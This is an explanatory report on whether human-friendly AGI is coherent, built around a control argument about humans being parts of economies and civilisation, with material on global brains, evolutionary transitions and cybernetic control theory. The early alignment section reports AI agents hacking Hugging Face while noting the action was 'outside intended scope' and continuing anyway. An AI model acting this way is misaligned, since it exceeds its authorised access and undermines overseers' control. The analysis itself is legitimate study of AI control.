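# Is human-friendly AGI a coherent idea if humans are parts of systems they cannot control?

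## The claim and the argument behind it

A human-friendly artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks and whose long-run effects would be good for humans. Since the early 2000s, researchers have mostly treated building one as the design problem of finding the right goals, giving them to the machine, and making sure they last. Some critics think this project cannot succeed. They point out that humans are components of economies, states and a worldwide technological civilisation, which nobody controls. An AGI will come out of these systems and work inside them, so on this view its builders cannot decide what it eventually does, however they design it.

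### Artificial general intelligence, alignment and friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, unlike narrow AI, which is good at one thing, such as chess. Published definitions differ in how much ability they require. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* requires skill across at least the range of intellectual tasks that a human can perform. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, finds the term unclear and reports that most writers mean a system whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal human's. She thinks this is the wrong thing to watch for. Chatbots already work across many subjects, far faster than people in some respects and worse in others, and she argues that such "savant systems" could one day surpass humans in everything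 without ever being humanlike.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised the concern before the term existed, writing in 1960 that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann (2026) cites Wiener's warning alongside a 2026 failure in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed the attack as a "misalignment incident". One agent's output included the words "outside intended scope", followed shortly by "We should continue".

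"Friendly AI" is the earlier term for the same ambition. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used it to mean AI systems that benefit humans and do not harm them. He applied it to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far they later outgrow their makers. He proposed designing benevolent goals, not giving machines a pleasant manner or copying the human instincts for friendship. He focused on goals because two of his ground rules exclude other safeguards. A solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing falsehoods, because such solutions fail in the long term, and designers should assume that they cannot restrain an AI by force. As a rough summary of what the goals should bring about, he offered "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and admitted that the phrase would make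 sense to people but not to a young AI.

According to a note in the wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, researchers began replacing the term "friendly AI" with "AI alignment" around 2015. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Friendly AI*, already called it an "old term" for an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealised version of humane values, such as what people would want if they knew more. In this usage, some AIs are neither friendly nor unfriendly, such as a system that considers only short-term objectives.

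Other writers have used "friendly" more loosely. The essay *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* criticizes a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for reasoning that anyone able to design a friendly question-answering machine could most likely design any kind of friendly AI. That inference makes sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function (a safe ranking of outcomes for the machine to pursue), but not if it means only low-risk, since a machine could be low-risk just because it does nothing except answer questions.

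In 2009 and 2010, editors of the wiki entry also argued about whether good effects are enough to make an AI friendly. One editor imagined an AI that starts by tossing a fair coin, then destroys humanity on heads or solves an open problem in mathematics on tails. If friendliness depends only on effects, this AI is friendly whenever the coin lands tails, which the editor thought silly. Another editor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that one judges a system by what one can expect of it, not by what happened.

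Großmann makes a similar point about alignment with a hypothetical case in which an AI system in 2000 devises the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The system did nothing wrong by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on outcomes would retrospectively classify the system as misaligned. Anyone who sets out to design a friendly AGI must therefore produce good effects that people had reason to expect from the design.

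### Three senses of "friendly"

All this leaves open whom the AGI is supposed to be good for. "Friendly" can mean good for each person, so that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been without it. It can also mean good for humanity as a whole, even if some people lose out, or it can mean obedient to humans. An AGI might be good for humanity while obeying no one, for example if it ended all wars by overruling every government. One that carried out a dictator's orders to the letter would be obedient but terrible for most people alive.

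Yudkowsky's 2001 definition combines the first two senses. He pictured any preference that humans have in common as a cloud of points in a space of possible outcomes, densest where outcomes satisfy the preference well. When the clouds of all humans are overlaid, altruistic preferences cluster around a clear centre because they are much the same for everyone, while selfish preferences spread thin because each centres on a different person. On this definition, the AI's values should rest on what humanity shares in this way, not on its programmer's personality.

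So far this is friendliness to humanity as a whole, but Yudkowsky added a condition about individuals. If the method left some choices open, what any one person stood to gain or lose from them had to be tiny compared with the gain everyone shared. He also did not want the AI simply to obey its programmers. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all of them were mistaken about what that was, though it should remain sensitive to their intentions, including any intention that it be independent of them.

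Many people want AGI to be obedient as well as beneficial. *Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from AGI agents, describes a general desire that AGI stay under human control and exist only to serve human needs.

### The control argument

The critics argue from four premises. They use "larger system" to mean an organised whole that includes humans as parts and shows patterns no individual chose. Control is roughly the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

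1. Humans are components of larger systems, such as economies, states and a technological civilisation.
2. A component cannot control the system it belongs to.
3. An AGI comes out of such a system and acts within it, and the system settles the AGI's long-run conduct.
4. Designing a friendly AGI requires control of its long-run conduct.

Therefore humans cannot design a human-friendly AGI.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Humans are components of a larger system, and components cannot control the system they belong to, so humans cannot control it. That system determines what the AGI does in the long run, so controlling the AGI's conduct would require controlling the system. A friendly design requires control over the AGI's conduct, so humans cannot produce one.

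The argument is valid only if its key terms keep the same meanings throughout. "Settles" must mean that the system leaves designers no independent influence over the outcome, because they might be able to counteract a system that only pushed toward one. "Control" must mean the same thing in premise 2, which denies it, as in premise 4, which requires it. If premise 2 denied only complete control and premise 4 required only a modest amount, the conclusion would not follow. "Humans" must also refer to the same people throughout, because the limits on one person's power over an economy differ from the limits on everyone's combined power.

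The conclusion is about design. It allows that an AGI might turn out well by luck, as the coin-tossing AI does half the time.

This four-premise argument is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom defends the whole. *Technosphere*, by the geologist Peter Haff (2023), comes closest to the first two premises. Haff uses "technosphere" to mean the interlinked network of the world's humans and their technological artefacts, which he holds is "largely beyond human control". His earlier *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) includes a rule that explains why: a human cannot control a technological system that expresses more behaviours than the human does. Both works are about the place of technology in the history of the Earth, not AGI design.

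Schneider expects many people to become nodes in a "global brain", a planet-wide network of AI systems, devices and users in which information flows to and from each person. She fears that AI services from separate companies will organise themselves into "megasystems" that escape the usual alignment techniques. This is one way a larger system could determine what AI does. Großmann reaches a related view from the study of complex systems. He argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that agents that are each aligned can form a harmful collective, and a well-behaved collective can still do damage once it interacts with institutions and changing incentives. His claim is weaker than the control argument, because he grants that people can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems under restricted conditions.

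A reader's comment on the online essay *The Control Problem* contains a version of premise 3 that is more about matter than institutions. The reader takes the essay's central idea to be that machines' physical needs are a better guide to their long-run tendencies than the purposes people give them. The thesis of substrate-needs convergence develops this idea. The reader doubts that this amounts to a proof that control is impossible.

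Alignment researchers often take something like premise 4 for granted. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that humans can control advanced AI, quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. They concede that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but they are hopeful because designers decide an AGI's goals and how it pursues them. According to the control argument, friendliness does depend on designers determining the AGI's conduct in this way, but they cannot do it.

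A separate argument, the target argument, is about the goal rather than the means. Human values conflict with one another, and the larger system people live in keeps changing them, so "friendly to humans" does not give a designer a definite goal.

Großmann defends a closely related view, and adds that AI systems may change the values people later use to judge them. The arguments about goals and control are independent, because humans might have complete control of an AGI but no definite goal to give it, or a perfectly clear goal but not enough control to achieve it.

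### Incoherent, impossible or merely difficult

Critics of friendly AGI say that it "cannot" exist or that nobody "can" build it, and these words cover claims of very different strength. An idea is incoherent when its own description rules it out. For example, we know without any experiment that there are no square circles, because nothing can be both square and a circle. People can describe a perpetual motion machine without contradiction, but it is impossible in practice because the laws of thermodynamics prevent anyone from making one work.

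In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's reply to people who declare Friendly AI impossible when they first hear of it. Yudkowsky gives heavier-than-air flight as an example of something that was difficult but not impossible. He considers "it cannot be done" an enormously strong claim, which people should make only after studying the problem in the best technical detail available.

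A long record of failure does not by itself show which of the last two cases applies. *The Control Problem* asks whether researchers who test one design after another for a safe AGI differ in any essential way from the medieval inventors who kept redesigning the perpetual motion machine. By contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures are little evidence of a problem's difficulty unless they yield a proof of impossibility.

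The control argument leaves the idea of human-friendly AGI coherent, just as the idea of a perpetual motion machine is coherent even though no one can build one. Someone who accepts all four premises can still describe a human-friendly AGI and even hope to get one by luck. However, if premise 2 were true by the very meaning of "component" and "control", the idea of humans designing a friendly AGI would contradict itself, although the idea of the AGI would not. The target argument is the stronger charge of incoherence, because if it succeeds, the phrase "human-friendly AGI" describes nothing definite.

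Some authors deny only that alignment can be complete. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues that perfect alignment is unattainable. *Position Paper* calls building powerful AGI agents inconsistent with complete alignment or near-total human control "even in principle", which sounds like a charge of incoherence. But it also proposes "bounded alignment", on which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. An AGI that met this standard would be imperfectly aligned but could still be friendly in any of the three senses, at least most of the time. So one can deny that perfect alignment is possible and still think that human-friendly AGI is coherent and achievable.

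This report tests premise 1 in the sections on larger systems. It tests premise 2 in the sections on the meaning of control, on parts and wholes, and on how societies have steered technologies, and premise 3 in the sections on human influence over society and on machine ecosystems. It examines premise 4 in the sections on guaranteeing an AGI's behaviour and on friendliness without human control, and the target argument in the section on whether "friendly to humans" describes a definite goal.

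## The larger systems humans are said to be parts of

Premise 1 of the control argument, that humans are components of larger systems, is trivially true in one sense. Anyone who buys bread or pays tax takes part in an economy, and the economy has features, such as its inflation rate, that no individual chose. Some writers make the stronger claim that people are becoming something like the cells of a worldwide brain, or one half of a new kind of organism. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that people are parts of society at all. These accounts also leave unclear whether the larger system has goals of its own, which people might have to work against, or merely displays patterns.

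### Telling goals from patterns

The philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour as plastic and persistent. Plastic behaviour can reach the same result from different starting points and by different routes, and persistent behaviour continues towards the result despite disturbances. These properties are not quite enough, because a marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom wherever someone drops it. A stricter test requires a mechanism that corrects for disturbances and exists because it tends to bring the result about, whether through design, learning or natural selection. The bowl contains no such mechanism. For the goal to be the system's own, the system must also keep pursuing it when its members are trying to achieve something else.

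A traffic jam fails this test. It can outlast every car in it, since cars join at the back and leave at the front, and it may even drift backwards while the cars move forwards. But if the police open another lane and the jam clears, nothing in the jam works to restore it. New drivers may fill the extra lane for their own reasons, and the jam then returns the way the marble does.

An ant colony passes the test. If a predator eats many of the foragers, workers from other tasks can replace them, and the colony keeps collecting food. Natural selection favoured colonies whose workers responded this way. The ants don't need to have the colony's success in mind, and Schneider points out that a single ant has no conception of how its colony works. The human body passes even more clearly. It sweats or shivers to keep its temperature steady, and many of its cells die on schedule for the benefit of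 the rest.

A company is a harder case. It replaces staff who leave, finds new suppliers and drops products that stop selling. People designed it to do these things, but it can also pursue profit against the wishes of people inside it. A manager who regrets selling a product may go on selling it because the board would replace anyone who stopped. However, the owners can change the company's purpose or close it, which a body's cells cannot do to the body. A company therefore has goals that some of its members do not share, but only as long as other people keep those goals in place.

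The control argument does not depend on the larger system having goals. A traffic jam has no goals, yet it determines the speed of every driver in it, and an economy might determine what an AGI does in the same way. Goals matter more to anyone who wants to change the system, because a jam ends when its cause is removed, whereas a system with goals may find another way to the same result.

### The global brain

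The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has argued since the 1990s that the internet is joining people and computers into a "global brain". He bases this on the idea that intelligence is distributed. The knowledge needed to build a computer or run a power grid, for example, is spread over many people, documents and machines, and problems get solved as information passes between them. He and his colleague Johan Bollen also proposed that the web could learn roughly as a brain does, by strengthening the links between pages that people often visit one after another.

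Schneider finds the older versions of this idea utopian, because their proponents did not foresee misaligned AI or the harms of social media. She also does not claim that a global brain would be conscious, or that it would include the entire internet. Her own argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until one or more "hyperintelligent" AIs exist. These are either superintelligent, meaning better than humans at everything, or savant systems.
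2. At least one of them is a global brain. It has an integrated worldwide presence on the internet, includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and is a complex adaptive system, like an economy, whose elements adapt to one another and can produce unexpected results together.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of this system by connecting to it.
4. If the first three premises hold, the connected people are part of a global brain.

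A node is anything that supplies the system with sensory information or carries out a computation for it. A camera that films a beach is a one-way node because it sends information but receives none. A dynamical node, or "d-node", also receives feedback. People could become d-nodes through brain implants, but Schneider thinks phones and social media are enough. A user's clicks go to the platform, its algorithms choose what to show next, and this affects what the user believes and clicks on afterwards. Schneider regards premises 1 and 3 as already true. She is unsure about premise 2 because companies and governments may hide what their systems can do, but in January 2025 she expected it to become true within five to ten years.

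Premise 4 is open to doubt. A patient and a doctor also exchange information and change each other's behaviour, but this does not make the patient part of the doctor. Something more must distinguish a component of a system from a person who merely deals with it. Schneider herself says the boundary is difficult to find, since several networks, some of them secret, may use the same app, and people may not know which systems they are nodes in, or how many.

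Even if people are nodes, the network need not have goals of its own. Schneider's definition of a global brain includes both a "leashed in" one, which an organisation controls and whose goals could be the organisation's, and an autonomous one, which frames goals and acts on them independently. As a warning of what interacting AIs might do, she cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek and began stockpiling objects to gain an advantage. The designers had not foreseen this strategy, but the agents were still trying to win the game they had been trained to play. Stronger evidence for an autonomous global brain would be a network that kept restoring some result after its owners, its users and the designers of its separate AIs had all tried to prevent it.

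People might also be a very small part of such a system. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of books on advanced AI, reports the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's argument that machines could in principle compute far more than brains. De Garis concludes that any hybrid of the two must either hold back its machines or become almost entirely nonhuman, with perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking left to people. Goertzel replies that humans have not made ants or bacteria obsolete, so a far more capable intelligence need not make humans obsolete. His reply gives people a reason to hope for survival, but they might have as little say in what that intelligence does as ants have in what humans do.

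### Luhmann's society without people

Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist, held that society consists of communications, not people. In *Social Systems* (1984) he borrowed the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who had used it to describe how living cells continually produce their own components. Luhmann thought that social systems do the same with communications. A court ruling refers to earlier rulings and gives later courts something to refer to. A payment enables its recipient to make another payment.

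Luhmann placed people in society's environment because thoughts and bodies are not communications. He still held that society needs people, since someone has to say or write a thing before anyone can understand it, just as a game of chess needs players although it consists only of moves. But a private thought becomes part of society only once the person communicates it and others take it up.

If Luhmann is right, premise 1 is false as it stands, because people are not components of society. Premise 2 then does not apply to them, because it is about what components cannot do. A defender of the control argument could reword both premises to say that people depend on systems of communication that they cannot control. Luhmann would largely agree, because he thought that people can disturb such a system but cannot determine how it responds. But the revised argument would need its own reason why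 outsiders lack control, since people routinely control many things that they are not parts of.

One can also accept Luhmann's description for some purposes and keep the ordinary one for others. Someone studying legal reasoning may need only the rulings, but someone studying who benefits from the law has to count the people. Neither description shows that society has goals, because a system can reproduce itself without aiming to. A fire, for example, keeps itself going by producing the heat that ignites more fuel, but it does not look for another way to keep burning when the fuel runs out.

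### A new evolutionary individual

Some biologists consider whether humans could become parts of a larger organism, as cells did. In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. This is how genes formed chromosomes, single cells formed multicellular bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of a paper by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who ask whether humans and AI might go through such a transition together. They imagine a worldwide AI system that does not copy itself but advises people and mediates between them, both learning from humanity and shaping it. Competition and economic pressure could produce such a system without anyone designing the whole.

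A transition requires more than close dependence. The collectives must differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. If these inherited differences then cause some collectives to leave more offspring than others, natural selection acts on the collectives themselves and can produce traits that benefit each collective as a whole.

The distant ancestors of animal cells, for example, lived and divided alone. Now only the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, produces the next generation, so a liver cell's genes are normally passed on only if the animal breeds. A liver cell that divides without restraint may outcompete its neighbours for a time, but the tumour usually dies with the animal. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes rare exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, where cancer cells pass from one animal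 to another and evolve as separate lineages.

By this standard, as Rainey says in the 2026 paper, the AI system that he and Hochberg imagined would not form a new individual with humans merely by becoming indispensable. An AI that persists without reproducing could change which humans have the most children, and so help selection act on humans and AI together, but the combination would have no offspring of its own. Rainey describes two routes that could meet the standard. AI systems might copy themselves, evolve, and enter partnerships with humans, much as two kinds of microbe once merged into the complex cell. Or parents might pass AI systems on to their children, so that each pairing of human and AI descended from earlier pairings. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey had already argued that the second route would take little more than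 copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. He considered it far more likely than humans evolving into something like an ant colony.

Companies could change in a similar way. They vary and compete, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* notes that they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a portable AI system held all of a company's routines and knowledge, someone could copy it elsewhere, where it could recruit new staff and form a similar company. Competition would then favour the companies that produced the most successful descendants, and these companies would tend to keep the people who complied with the AI's routines. Such a company would come closer to having its own goals than today's companies, because selection could preserve a routine that neither the owners nor the staff wanted.

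None of this shows that a transition has begun. Rainey can point only to early elements of one, such as the devices and data that parents already pass on to their children. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* presents his 2026 paper as a way to recognise a transition rather than predict one. Other researchers have proposed that human groups became higher-level organisms long ago. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one proposal in which a closed group of people and its unique culture together form a "sociont", which emerged more than half a million years ago. The same article raises the question of how anyone could assess guesses about an organism that may not exist or may only be starting to emerge. Rainey's requirements partly answer this, because researchers can check whether groups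 produce new groups that resemble them and whether some leave more descendants as a result.

A combination that met these requirements might still not have a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats this as a separate question and asks what further organisation would make a human–AI composite a cognitive individual. Plants are evolutionary individuals and grow towards light, but most biologists do not believe they have thoughts. A larger system could likewise pass the test for goals without understanding what it was doing.

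### Open-ended intelligence

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels question whether goals are the right thing to look for. In their 2015 paper on "open-ended intelligence", which Goertzel discusses, they define intelligence as a process in which many different interacting agents reach progressively higher levels of coordination. As the agents resolve their disparities, they form integrated groups that become new individuals, distinct from their surroundings. No goal set in advance directs the process. Weinbaum and Veitas find examples in the evolution of life, the development of brains, beehives, slime moulds, and human societies with their technologies.

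Goertzel contrasts this with the common picture of an intelligent system as maximising a fixed reward. He points out that people constantly revise their goals and sometimes abandon long-cherished ones. An open-ended intelligence could do the same, and even its boundary with its environment could change. He therefore wonders whether it makes sense to ask what a global brain's goals would be.

Even if a system's goals change, it still makes sense to ask whether it has a goal during a particular period. A person who gives up medicine for music has one goal before the change and another after it, and an observer could detect both by seeing which obstacles the person worked around. Coordination alone is weaker evidence that a group has a goal, because drivers coordinate when they merge into one lane, yet the queue they form has no goal.

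Goertzel thinks that society has "its own self-organizing directions of growth". As evidence, he notes that even very powerful people have limited power. Barack Obama, for example, had difficulty closing the Guantanamo prison as US president. But Obama was blocked mainly by opposition in Congress, so the example shows some people's goals blocking another person's. In a message that Goertzel quotes, Weinbaum doubts that humanity is a single agent yet. He compares it to an embryo with an indefinite gestation period, whose behaviour depends on so many internal interactions that there is no single answer to what it should do.

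### Being a part without existing for the whole

People have interests of their own, which comparisons with cells can obscure by suggesting that people exist for the sake of society. Schneider uses the term "dissolvence" for the freedom that parts lose when they form a new whole, as when cells join into an organism or individuals into a community. Both lose freedom, but a cell has no interests to set against the body's. When biologists speak of a cell's reproductive interests, they mean only its success in leaving descendants. A skin cell has no feelings or preferences, so its death is no misfortune for it, whereas a citizen can suffer, make plans, and object to a sacrifice that would benefit society.

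Dependence does not remove this difference. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes how organisms that rely on others for essential functions typically lose the ability to exist without them. Most city dwellers would also struggle to survive without farms, power stations and hospitals. But people built power stations for their own use, and they do not exist to serve those stations in the way that a heart exists to pump blood for the body.

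A merger of humans and AI could therefore succeed as an organism and still be bad for the people in it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares the position humans might occupy to that of mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living microbes, but they have lost most of their genes and come under the control of the cell's nucleus. Humans might become similarly essential and subordinate, and having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried. In a press release from the German science news service idw, he says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and yet led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". This is reassuring only if one judges the outcome by the whole organism, because people, unlike the microbes, have plans and preferences that a merger could frustrate.

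Rainey and Hochberg want people to study past transitions so that they can steer their own evolution with AI and keep human agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* says that the future depends on how societies govern the integration of AI. Both recommendations assume that people can steer a system they belong to, which contradicts premise 2 of the control argument.

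## What it means to be in control

Whether people can control a system they belong to depends partly on what "control" means. Someone who grabs a runaway cart may slow it down without deciding where it ends up. Engineers, philosophers and sociologists disagree about how much more a person must be able to do to be in control, and premise 2 of the control argument is far more plausible on some of their accounts than on others.

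### Feedback and the control loop

Norbert Wiener thought of control as using communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026). Feedback means that the results of an action affect what the controller does next. A heater on a timer has no feedback, because it runs for the same hour every morning whatever the weather. A thermostat has feedback because it keeps measuring the room's temperature, switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

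Chin and colleagues divide this loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. A fault in any of them can break the loop. A thermostat fails if it sits above a radiator, where it measures the wrong temperature, or if it takes a reading only once a year. The controller must also sense what its last action did, or it cannot correct its mistakes.

Even a complete loop can fail if its information arrives late. In a shower with a long pipe, a bather who finds the water cold turns the tap, feels no change, and turns it further. The water then comes out scalding, and the bather overcorrects the other way. To avoid this, the bather needs to know about the delay. Roger Conant and the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued more generally in 1970 that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. A thermostat's model is as simple as "heating makes the room warmer". A government's model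 of an economy has to include people who change their plans when they hear what the government intends to do.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller also needs enough different responses, and Ashby (1956) worked out the minimum. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities, such as the disturbances that might upset a system or the responses available to its regulator.

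Suppose a greenhouse loses a whole number of degrees overnight, from 1 to 12, and its heater has three settings, which add 4, 8 or 12 degrees. At any one setting, each of the 12 losses leads to a different final temperature. The gardener knows the loss in advance and wants the greenhouse to end the night as close to its starting temperature as possible without falling below it. The best plan is to add 4 degrees for losses of 1 to 4, 8 degrees for losses of 5 to 8, and 12 degrees for losses of 9 to 12. The greenhouse then ends the night 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees above its starting temperature, so four outcomes remain.

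No plan could leave fewer than four final temperatures, because each setting can produce a given final temperature from only one of the losses. Three settings can therefore produce it from at most three losses, so covering all 12 takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 final temperatures. To guarantee the same temperature every night, the gardener would need 12 settings. Ashby's slogan for this was "only variety can destroy variety", which appears in the Cybernetics Society's collection of his aphorisms.

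*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon showed that when corrections to a noisy message are sent through a second channel, the capacity of that channel limits how much of the noise they can remove. The same limit applies to a regulator, with disturbances in place of noise and responses in place of corrections.

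People often take the law to mean that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn reject this stronger version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, because some disturbances die away without any response. They express the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that matter, V(D) that of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, and K the amount that passive buffering removes. Subtraction takes the place of division because the formula measures variety in logarithms. In the greenhouse, log₂12 − log₂3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. If thick glass reduced the possible losses to six, K would be 1 bit, and a heater with suitable settings could bring the number of outcomes down to two.

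Their example of a simple controller in a complicated world is a bacterium that must find food and avoid poisons. Its only two actions are to increase or decrease its random movement. These are normally enough, because a bacterium that moves more in bad places and less in good ones tends to end up somewhere good, without needing a separate response to every poison.

The same applies to large social systems. Nobody could respond separately to every event in an economy, but many events cancel out or don't affect the outcome someone cares about. How much Ashby's law limits control therefore depends on the goal. A government that wants to prevent famine needs a much smaller variety of responses than one that wants to fix the price of every kind of bread.

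### Kalman's test

The number of responses is not all that matters, because a controller might have thousands of responses and no way for any of them to affect the thing it wants to change. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman devised a test for this. It applies to systems whose condition at time t is a list of n numbers, x(t), and changes according to the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

Here u(t) is the input the controller chooses. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another from one step to the next, and B describes which of them the input acts on directly. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Kalman showed that a system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B] has rank n, meaning that we can pick n of its columns such that none is a linear combination of the others.

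The test works because the effect of an input spreads through the system over time. A push changes the state by B at once, by AB one step later, by A²B a step after that, and so on. The controller can reach every state only if these effects can be combined to produce a change in any direction. Steps beyond the nth add no new directions.

A trolley on a track gives a small example. Its speed is x₁, its position is x₂, and the controller can only push it, which changes the speed:

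x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

So A has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and B is the column (1, 0). Multiplying gives AB = (1, 1), which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. The controller can set both the speed and the position, even though its force directly changes only the speed. To move a stationary trolley one metre and stop it there, the controller applies a force of 1 and then a force of −1. After the first push the speed is 1 and the position is still 0, and after the second the speed is 0 and the position is 1.

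If speed no longer affected position, the rows of A would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). AB would then equal B, and the rank would fall to 1. The controller could still set the speed to any value, but the position would never change.

A controller can thus steer a whole system by acting on a small part of it, provided that the parts are connected in the right way. So premise 2 does not follow from the fact that people act directly on only a small part of an economy. But a system can pass Kalman's test and still be impractical to control. If speed affected position only a thousandth as strongly, the rank would still be 2, but moving the trolley one metre would take pushes of 1,000 and −1,000, which may be more than any real motor can supply.

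The test also ignores disturbances, and it shows only whether the controller can reach a state, not whether it can stay there. A trolley can pass the 3-metre mark at a speed of 5, but one step later it is at 8 metres. Finally, the test applies only if A stays the same while the controller acts. This is true of trolleys but often not of people. For example, shoppers who expect a tax rise next month may buy more this month and so change the relationship the government was relying on.

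### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues want a definition of control that covers a governing party or a schoolteacher as well as someone operating a heater or a trolley. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish, but they don't control the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever they did. A lottery winner doesn't control the lottery either, because they would almost certainly lose if they played again.

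They call whoever sets the goals the "entity" and whatever it uses to achieve them the "system". The two can overlap. The United States government set the goal of landing a person on the Moon, and the system that achieved it included parts of the same government, along with companies and up to 400,000 workers at the programme's height.

Chin and colleagues argue that being in control has four conditions:

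1. The entity can keep setting goals, and can change them when they fail or stop being worthwhile.
2. The system has a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
3. The system has requisite variety, so that it can cope with the disturbances it meets.
4. The goals of the system's parts fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

They illustrate the conditions with a delivery company. If snow closes a road, the company must notice, decide what to do, and have another way to send the parcels. If it has no other way, it must give up on delivering today and set a new goal. Its drivers must also want to deliver the parcels, or at least want the pay that depends on it. The company can ignore the drivers' other goals, such as learning the guitar, as long as they don't affect the deliveries.

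A response that a system never uses does not help it stay in control. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will actually do its effective variety. A heater powerful enough to warm a house in a blizzard won't do so if someone has set it never to run at full power. Replacing one part of a system with another can also reduce variety without anyone noticing. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, which reportedly resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took eleven. But service got much worse in unusual cases, and the company began hiring people again.

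The third and fourth conditions can conflict. A driver who may choose any route can get around more obstacles, but can also use that freedom to neglect the job. Strict rules make this less likely, but leave the driver stuck when the permitted road is closed. An organisation may therefore have to give up some control over details to keep control of the result, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the "control paradox".

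This means that control always belongs to a particular entity and applies at a particular level. The company controls whether parcels arrive on time but not how each driver takes a corner. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock to another field without knowing where each sheep will walk. Humanity is the hardest case. Chin and colleagues treat it as an entity but say it has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop, and that its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and their institutions. A company might therefore control an AI system while humanity does not control how AI affects the world.

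A drawback of the definition is that people could seem to gain control by wanting less. A prisoner who came to want only what the guards allowed, and arranged it every day, would be setting and achieving goals. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by separating being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal. The prisoner may be in control of when to exercise but not of leaving. Premise 4 is about one particular goal, a friendly AGI, so wanting less does not help to meet it.

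Chin and colleagues also hold that no entity has absolute control, since any loop can fail and no system can cope with every disturbance. Even engineers who work on a bridge from outside it lack absolute control, yet they design safe bridges. Premise 2 therefore has to deny that humans can reliably bring about an outcome they choose.

### Meaningful human control

People debating autonomous weapons usually ask for something different, "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The term still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

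The best-known philosophical account of control is by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and responded to reasons, so that a strong enough reason against the action would have prevented it. Applied to machines, this means that a weapon or a car should respond to the relevant human reasons, and that we should be able to trace responsibility for what it does to particular people.

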